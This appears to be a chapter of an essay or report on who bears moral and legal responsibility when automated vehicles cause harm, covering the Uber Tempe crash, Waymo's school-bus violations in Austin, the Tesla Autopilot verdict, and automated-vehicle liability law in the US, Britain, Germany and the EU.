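Critics say the argument demands too much foresight. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, but he knows that driving drunk is dangerous, and that is enough to blame him. A robotaxi company can foresee harm in the same general way. If the fleet of 1,000 cars described earlier were as deadly as human drivers, it would average one death every 740 days. Its owner could be 99 percent sure of at least one death within ten years, without knowing where or how it would happen.

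A defender can reply that this makes the company responsible for taking the risk, and the risk may have been reasonable. If its engineers tested carefully and the cars are safer than human drivers, it seems unfair to blame them for a rare death. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept this in *The Risk of Autonomous Machines* (2023), but deny that it leaves a gap in responsibility. They argue that the death is a blameless accident if the risk was reasonable, and that the people who designed, built or regulated the machine are indirectly to blame if the risk was too high. Their argument is logically persuasive, though it may not satisfy the victim's family. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people want to see a wrongdoer punished, and that when a robot causes harm there will often be no suitable person to punish.

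Others object to the claim about control, because a company chooses where its cars drive, how fast, in what weather and when to withdraw them. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people and automated cars work together, with the people as supervisors who can stop or alter the machine. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) warn that AI agents with reckless attitudes to risk might open responsibility gaps, but they also argue that developers have moral duties concerning the attitudes they build in. A developer who gives a planner a low penalty for entering a closed lane has made a decision about road workers' safety, even if training determines the rest of the car's behaviour.

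This kind of control is coarse, because a manager who approves a launch in Austin does not decide how a car will treat a particular bus. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in 2018. Under their test, people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A company could fail this test by dividing the work so finely that no one understood all of it.

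A company may deserve blame even if no individual employee does, which offers a way round this difficulty. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this idea in *Group Agency* (2011), partly with examples in which a group's decision differs from what most of its members think. Suppose a three-member safety board will resume a service only if a software fix works and the monitoring is adequate. It votes on each question separately.

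| | Does the fix work? | Is the monitoring adequate? | Would this member resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Under its procedure, the board must resume the service because a majority answered yes to each question, even though two of the three members think it should not. If a car then injures someone, B and C can each truthfully say they thought the service was unsafe. The company still made the decision, and it could have used a better procedure.

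A company can respond to criticism by changing its procedures, which is a large part of what blame is for. Sceptics object that a company can't feel guilt any more than a machine can, and that its shareholders and staff bear the cost of a fine.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant raise a different objection to the argument in *Find the Gap* (2024). They cite evidence that people also have limited insight into and control over their own behaviour, yet still hold each other responsible. They argue that mutual vulnerability is missing with AI. A person who harms someone can be hurt by the victim's anger and change as a result, whereas a machine has nothing at stake.

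Lauritz Munch and colleagues argued in 2023 that a gap in responsibility can be good if it spares individuals from unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues reject this, because unclear responsibility also exposes operators to unfair blame and makes it harder to learn from mistakes.

The responsibility gap argument is weakest for robotaxi fleets. One company writes the software, owns the cars, records their trips and can change every car within days, so it has more control and foresight than almost any human driver's employer. The argument is more plausible when applied to the owner of a private car whose manufacturer changes the software overnight, but the manufacturer still has control. The remaining cases are mostly rare harms that occur despite careful work, and it is doubtful that anyone should be blamed for them.

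### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the human nearest to it too readily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the person absorbs the blame for the failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

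Her cases include two with conventional automation, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were real, but the automation had reduced their practice and then returned control to them when the airspeed readings were unreliable, much as Bainbridge had predicted. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents also prompted early criticism of the pilots.

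A moral crumple zone therefore differs from a scapegoat, who may have done nothing wrong. To show that someone was a moral crumple zone, an investigator would need evidence that the person had little real control and was blamed out of proportion to it. Ryan and colleagues use a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who bears liability for an AI system's outputs without having created them and perhaps without having understood them.

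### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-documented case is the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with an automated test vehicle. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in November 2019, with a timeline from the car's data. Lidar, which appears in the table, measures distance with lasers.

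| Seconds before impact | What the system detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Keeps its speed of about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Lidar labels her an unknown object that is not moving | Keeps its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object | Predicts that she will stay out of its lane |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle | Still predicts no conflict |
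| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the lane | Recognises the danger but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Collision now unavoidable | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits her at about 39 mph |

The wrong labels were ordinary model errors, but the design made their effects worse. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. At an ordinary walking pace she covered about 4 metres in three seconds, so a program that kept those positions could have detected that she was crossing, regardless of the label. The designers also hadn't allowed for people walking across the road away from a pedestrian crossing, so a correct label might not have been enough.

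Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because false alarms had been making the car brake hard. The delay gave the system time to check the danger, or the operator time to take over. After that, the car would brake fully only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 16 mph. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

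Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own braking system, but the results suggest that Uber had removed an effective layer of protection and left the operator as the only substitute.

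The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the recordings from the camera that faced them. The other factors the NTSB listed were the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

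The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. The operator was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Ryan and colleagues list seven findings that contributed to the crash. They record a liability only for the operator and mark four of Uber's shortcomings as untested in court. They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to resolve questions of civil liability.

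The Tempe crash fits Elish's description only in part. The operator had a brake pedal, a clear duty and enough time to act, so she had far more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. But Uber made safety depend on her watching a competent machine for hours, which people do badly. She deserved some blame, but it was disproportionate that she alone went to court. In 2025, by contrast, a Florida jury held both a driver and Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash.

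Ryan and colleagues are more lenient towards Uber about its inadequate risk analysis. They treat the company's poor safety culture as morally attributable to it, but the inadequate risk analysis only as a cause, because staff worked under heavy pressure to deliver. That pressure may excuse the staff, but it is a weak excuse for Uber, which created much of it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had no human driver to hold responsible when they began to pass stopped school buses in 2025. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October after media reports of an incident in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a driverless car had gone around a bus and past its extended stop arm, close to where students were getting off.

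Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

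The five violations were weaker evidence against the update than the letter claimed. The district's 19 videos date from between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but NHTSA's copy of the recall filing shows that Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November. Some or all of the five may therefore have involved cars still running the old software. Later violations are harder to explain this way.

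Federal officials at NHTSA soon took up the district's demand, emailing Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused to stop. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided on a recall. Axios reported that when Waymo announced the recall, the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service.

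In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 19 December, a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, according to Education Week (2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

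The recall may have addressed only one of several faults. Waymo's filing describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off to get out of its way. It doesn't cover the cars that Hafezizadeh said had not stopped at all. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the district counted 19 violations.

### The question and the answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident of 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

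The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver then passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The car acted correctly until it received the remote agent's answer. The question sent to the agent covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer doesn't show which of these the agent got wrong. The wrong "No" sent the car past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting for a minute. Waymo could therefore have required a second agent to confirm any "No", although both agents would see the same camera images and might make the same mistake.

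The NTSB has not determined a cause. A separate Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance staff, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

### The federal query and the human figures

The incidents continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that a car passed an Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It wrote that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025.

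NHTSA gave no count. Its statement shows that the update didn't end the problem, but not that the cars got worse. The period after the update was several times longer than the period before it, so most incidents could have happened then even if they had become rarer. Only about five of the 24 incidents that the Austin district had made public by mid-January came after the update, so the agency must know of others.

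Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but does not show that violations have stopped, because schools are closed for much of the summer and few cities have cameras like Austin's.

Human drivers illegally pass school buses far more often in total. The Austin district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras in 2024, and now records a little over 7,000. Education Week reports a survey-based estimate of 42 million a year across the United States. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident it outperformed human drivers around school buses (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school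 buses*).

Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so total violations can't settle this. School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymo cars, a 65-fold difference. But a robotaxi is on the road for most of the day. If each one drove ten times as far as an ordinary car, the difference per mile would be 6.5-fold. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

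The right comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide, but neither it nor the district has published a figure for Austin. About half a school year had passed by mid-January, so human drivers had probably committed some 3,500 violations in Austin, and Waymo's 24 equal 0.7 percent of that. Its cars did better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.7 percent of the city's encounters with stopped buses, which seems unlikely for a small fleet.

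### Who was responsible on 12 January

The agent's answer, the car's movement and the software that let the car proceed after a one-word answer all contributed to the violation. The agent's task was to answer correctly, the automated driving system's was to do all the driving, and Waymo's was to design the exchange and train the agent.

It is too early to blame the agent. The agent may have been careless, or may have had a blurred image and a few seconds to decide. Blaming the incident on human error alone makes the agent a moral crumple zone, because the agent was in another state, saw one moment of the drive, and could not steer or brake.

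Waymo, by contrast, had both the foresight and the control that are missing according to the gap argument. By January it had known for months that its cars were passing school buses, had declared the problem fixed, and had refused a specific request to keep its cars away from the buses. Whether it deserves blame for refusing depends largely on how its cars compare with human drivers. If they were safer around school buses, withdrawing them would have moved passengers into more dangerous cars. If Koopman's estimate is closer to the truth, the refusal exposed children to a risk that Waymo could have removed by changing when its cars ran. Waymo had the data to find out, and should have published it when it refused.

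Nobody owed compensation, because nobody was hurt. Austin sends each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, so Waymo received them. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* puts the fine at $300. Even if all 24 violations had led to fines, Waymo would have paid $7,200. The other five drivers were each responsible for their own decision to pass the bus.

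### Mapping responsibility before an accident

Ryan and colleagues propose that companies work out who is responsible for what before a system goes into service. A team of engineers, lawyers and people who do the work lists the actors, which can be individuals, organisations or AI systems. The team also lists the actors' tasks and the resources they produce for each other, such as warnings or training data. It then draws a diagram that links each actor to its tasks and shows who relies on whose output.

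Next, the team uses a set of prompts to check whether each task might be insufficient, missing, late, incorrect or in conflict with another, and whether the actor assigned to it is unsuitable or overloaded. The prompts resemble the unsafe control actions in STPA, but they are also meant to find duties that nobody has been assigned. The table applies the method to the bus case. Its remedies are illustrations, since Waymo's internal procedures are not public.

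| Task | Who has it | Prompt | What could go wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the bus and its signals | The car | Insufficient | The car is unsure whether the signals are active | Stay stopped while unsure |
| Show the agent the scene | Waymo's engineers | Late | The image dates from before the stop arm came out | Send live video with the time on it |
| Answer the question | The remote agent | Incorrect | The agent clears an active bus | Ask two separate questions |
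| Check the answer against the cameras | Possibly nobody | Missing | The car accepts an answer that its own cameras contradict | Make the car ask again |
| Confirm that a fix works | Waymo | Insufficient | Tests cover only one of several faults | Let outsiders test with real buses |
| Decide when to suspend service | Waymo alone | Unsuitable | The company judges a risk to children against its own revenue | Agree on a limit with the district in advance |

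The last row addresses Koopman's questions about what criteria a company should use to stand down and whether outsiders should help make the decision. For example, Waymo and the district could have agreed that two violations in the month after a completed fix would keep the cars away from bus routes during school hours. A limit like this needs to be set before anyone has an interest in where it falls. Koopman also mentions milder measures, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using the online apps that show where school buses are.

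There is little evidence so far that the method prevents accidents. Ryan and colleagues tried it on the Tempe crash, where they already knew what had gone wrong, and on a medical system of their own. They acknowledge that it can't yet measure how much each party contributed and that judgements about blame remain subjective. A map can also be used to shift blame. If Waymo added "the agent confirms the signals" to the agent's duties without improving the agent's view, it would complete the map without making the agent any better able to do the job.

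### The records an investigator needs

A map of responsibilities drawn up before an incident shows what each person or organisation should have done. To find out what they did, an investigator has to add records from the day of the incident and the months before it.

| Record | What it would settle in the bus case |
|---|---|
| The car's detections and confidence before and after the answer | Whether the car still detected an active bus when it moved |
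| The images on the agent's screen, with times | Whether the agent could see the lights and stop arms |
| The agent's training, workload and time to answer | Whether the mistake was careless or the job unreasonable |
| The rule that turns an answer into a movement | Whether the car could have rejected a "No" |
| Test results for each software release | Whether Waymo had reason to believe its fix was complete |
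| Minutes of the safety committees | Who knew of the violations, and why the service continued |
| The number of encounters with stopped buses | Whether Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers |

The first four cover a single minute and are mostly about causes and the agent. The others are about the company, and an investigation that collected only the car's data would miss them. NHTSA began to widen its inquiry with *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which was meant to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents.

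Waymo holds nearly all of these records. It would have to preserve them from the moment of an incident to avoid what happened on the Cambrian line, where staff overwrote the logs that could have confirmed the cause. In Austin, the main independent record is the video from the buses, which showed the order the six vehicles passed in. Koopman notes that in Atlanta reports depended on somebody happening to see the car.

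## How the law assigns responsibility after an accident

In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and found nobody inside to cite. The department could only report the mistake to Waymo, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). California's rules on moving violations assumed a human driver, whereas Austin had been able to send its school bus citations to the cars' registered owner. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to send a notice to the company.

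A traffic ticket is only one of five main legal routes after an accident or a dangerous manoeuvre.

| Route | Who starts it | What they must prove | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offence | The police | The vehicle broke a traffic rule, and the accused was driving it | A fine or the loss of a driving licence |
| Negligence | The injured person | Someone who owed them care was careless, and this caused the injury | Compensation |
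| Product liability | The injured person | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | Compensation from the maker, even a careful one |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor | The accused committed a crime, such as causing a death by serious carelessness | Prison or a fine |
| Licence action | A regulator | The service is too dangerous or breaks its permit conditions | Limits on the service, or its suspension |

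In most countries a criminal court must be close to certain of guilt before it convicts, while in Britain and the United States a claim for compensation succeeds if it is more likely than not to be right. The same crash can therefore lead to compensation but no conviction. Victims can also receive compensation under product liability law when nobody deserves blame, so a responsibility gap need not leave them without money.

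### Proving a defect in learned software

American courts often ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. The claimant also has to show that the safer design would have prevented the crash. For the Boeing 737 MAX, an engineer could easily describe a safer design, in which the flight-control software MCAS compared readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. For a trained model, the safer design may be the same program trained on different examples, and nobody can tell from reading the model how that training would have changed its behavior.

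Suppose a car's detector misses 10 of every 1,000 cyclists at dusk. An expert retrains it with more pictures taken at dusk, and it now misses 4, all of them cyclists that the original also missed. The chance that better training would have prevented any one of the original misses is

(10 − 4) / 10 = 60 percent

This is just enough for a civil claim. If retraining had only cut the misses to 6, the chance would be 40 percent and every cyclist's claim would fail, although poor training caused four in ten of their injuries. A prosecutor could not rely on either figure.

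Judges are wary of deciding one person's case on statistics like these. A better method is to replay the car's recorded sensor data through both versions of the software. But if the new version brakes earlier, the recording no longer matches what the car would have seen, and an expert has to simulate the rest. The method also works only if the company kept the recording. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision for three years. That data covers the crash, but the claimant needs a court's help to get the company's training data, test results and records of near misses from earlier months.

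Claimants can avoid some of this by focusing on people's decisions, such as where the company let its software drive or what it told customers. The plaintiffs in the best-known Tesla case did so.

### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he suffered severe injuries.

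McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025, the jury valued the losses at $129 million and assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone.

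| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's bill | | | $242.6 million |

More than four-fifths of the bill is therefore punishment, which doesn't depend on the 33 percent at all.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety. Tesla replied that he alone was at fault, because he was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla also argued that carmakers don't "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers. Both accounts can be partly true, since a driver may override a system because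 he expects it to stop the car anyway. The jury's split is consistent with that.

Evidence was also hard to obtain in this case. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from a chip in the car. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla and opposing any duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides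 v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award should be reversed because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

The attorneys general of the same three states asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. Using Tesla's own share would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million and lower the company's total bill to $170 million. If the court used the full loss, the limit would be $387 million, and the punitive award is already below that.

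The plaintiffs filed their answer in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). No ruling had appeared by the end of that month.

Even if the verdict survives, it won't bind other juries, though Tesla has settled at least four similar lawsuits since. The verdict is also a poor guide to robotaxi cases. With nobody in the driver's seat, a jury would have to assign McGee's 67 percent share of responsibility to someone else, most obviously the company.

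### California's rules for driverless cars

California's new rules mostly concern the company's permit. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which records the alleged offence, the time and place, the number plate and whether the automation was engaged. The company has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and a record of the car's steering and braking commands.

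The regulation that creates these notices sets no fine, although press reports called them tickets. Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large technology company, and that a documented series of violations gives the DMV grounds to act. The notices can improve safety only if the DMV acts on them.

Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from a declared emergency area within two minutes, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Prompt answers would have helped dispatchers during the San Francisco power cut, but they would not have moved cars stuck in a queue.

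The DMV's main power is to restrict a permit. It can reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a test driver on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways, the limit applies at once. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the limit stays in force meanwhile. To have it lifted, the company has to show how it has corrected the problem, whereas in a product liability case an injured person has to prove that something is wrong with software they have never seen.

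The DMV can immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving software. This could backfire by giving companies a reason to delay calling a fault a defect. Federal law limits this incentive by requiring a report within five working days of deciding that a defect exists, but the company usually makes that decision itself.

California's Senate Bill 1246 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). From July 2028, local authorities will be able to fine a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000. The rule would probably have covered the car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the power cut, but not a car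 that blocked a fire engine for 20 minutes, which is long enough for a house to burn down.

### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving from the person to a company. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving and names an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, commits no offence through the car's driving while the system is on. They lose this immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time. They also remain responsible for things such as insurance and the car's condition. For vehicles that need nobody in that seat, a licensed operator takes on these duties.

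Regulators will be able to fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from them or gives them false information commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. The Act does not create a general offence for bad driving by software. Concealing a fault therefore carries more legal risk for a company than having one, which should encourage companies to report faults early.

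An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The insurer pays anyone injured by a car that was driving itself, and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident but not that its software was defective.

Parliament passed the 2024 Act in May of that year, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. The person in the driver's seat has no immunity until the car has authorisation, and a driver using driver assistance will never have it.

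German law places responsibility first on the vehicle's keeper, normally the person or company that runs it. The keeper must compensate people the vehicle injures even if nobody was careless, with a narrow exception for outside events that nobody could have prevented. This liability is capped at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if an automated system was driving. A law in force since July 2021 also allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. It requires a "technical supervisor", a remote person who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but is still a named person close to the failure, and so a likely moral crumple zone.

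A German victim can also sue the manufacturer, and such claims will soon be easier across the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. The directive expressly treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects introduced by their later updates. Cars already on the market stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes a car can bring it under the new rules.

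The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

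These rules would help the cyclist in the earlier example if she had no access to the detector. They would help her much less if an expert had tested it and estimated a 40 percent probability, which is hard to call likely.

### Why rail and air investigators leave blame to the courts

An independent body such as Britain's RAIB or Germany's BFU investigates serious rail and aviation accidents, but most road crashes get no such investigation. These bodies look for causes and recommend changes, and leave blame and compensation to others. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the international standard for aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation.

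Accident investigators need people to talk. A controller who expects his statement to convict him has good reason to stay silent about an alarm he ignored, and the next controller may then ignore it too. Annex 13 therefore protects witness statements and cockpit recordings unless the competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to future investigations. US law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages.

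Investigators can list a tired pilot, a vague manual and a badly placed sensor as contributing factors without deciding whether any one of them was decisive, but a criminal court has to connect a particular defendant to the deaths. The BFU could therefore name the contradictory rules on TCAS as a cause of the Überlingen collision, while the Swiss court later judged individual managers.

Safety investigations are never completely separate from legal ones. Prosecutors often investigate the same crash at the same time, and anyone can read the published safety report. The separation also fails if the safety investigators are not independent. The EU's railway agency criticised Spain's investigation of the Santiago derailment because people connected with the railway had taken part in it.

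Police investigate road crashes mainly to establish whether anyone committed an offence, while NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls. The NTSB investigates only a few road crashes. Britain's 2024 Act will create inspectors for incidents involving automated vehicles, whose role excludes assigning blame.

### The driver and the safety manager at Santiago

The derailment near Santiago de Compostela on 24 July 2013 killed 80 people. The train had only conventional automation. It approached a curve with an 80 km/h limit at about 200 km/h while its driver, Francisco José Garzón, was on the phone. He braked too late, and no system on that stretch enforced the limit.

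The prosecution centred on Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, who had been head of traffic safety at ADIF, which manages Spain's railway infrastructure. *El accidente de Angrois* (Vázquez and Pan, 2024) reports that in July 2024 a court sentenced both to two and a half years in prison.

In January 2026 an appeal court upheld Garzón's sentence and acquitted Cortabitarte. *Caso Alvia* (López Carbia, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The judges considered the phone call completely unnecessary and held that Garzón had repeatedly ignored visual and audible signals. They found no specific action that Cortabitarte had a duty to take but had not taken. They also found no proof that a different risk assessment would almost certainly have prevented the derailment. Cortabitarte had followed the standards for opening new lines and had no say over whether to install ETCS there.

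One judge dissented. She argued that there was a duty to assess the risk at the curve properly, and that the railway had transferred all of that risk to the driver.

The dissent better explains how the accident happened. On a curve like this, one lapse of attention was enough to derail the train, and drivers do have lapses. But the majority was deciding only whether one man was guilty. A proper assessment might have led ADIF to install automatic braking, or ADIF might have accepted the risk and done nothing. Courts that require near-certainty will rarely hold someone far from the controls responsible for an omission, but they will often hold the person at the controls responsible.

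The judgment is final, but Garzón may still be pardoned. The judge who convicted both men now supports a pardon for him and stresses that the appeal left her findings of fact about ADIF unchanged, according to *La jueza que condenó al maquinista del Alvia apoya ahora su indulto* (González, 2026). *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia* (González, 2026) reported that a court suspended his prison term on 15 October 2026 until the government decides on the pardon. A victims' group regretted that after 13 years nobody was responsible, according to *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada* (Pérez Vilar, 2026). The courts did find Garzón and the train operator, Renfe, liable for compensation, and an insurer has to pay more than €22 million.

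### The companies behind flight 447

French courts faced a similar problem of causation after the loss of Air France Flight 447, but the appeal had the opposite result. This accident, too, involved only conventional automation. Air France was accused of failing to train its crews to handle iced-up speed sensors, and Airbus of failing to warn airlines urgently enough about the sensors' faults. Both companies blamed the pilots, who had stalled the aircraft.

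A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023. It found that they had been negligent, but ruled that a "probable causal link" was not enough for a conviction (Jowhar, *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court*). It did accept their civil liability (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 crash. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots had acted. On this view, the companies still caused the deaths despite the pilots' mistakes, because poor training and weak warnings had made such mistakes likely.

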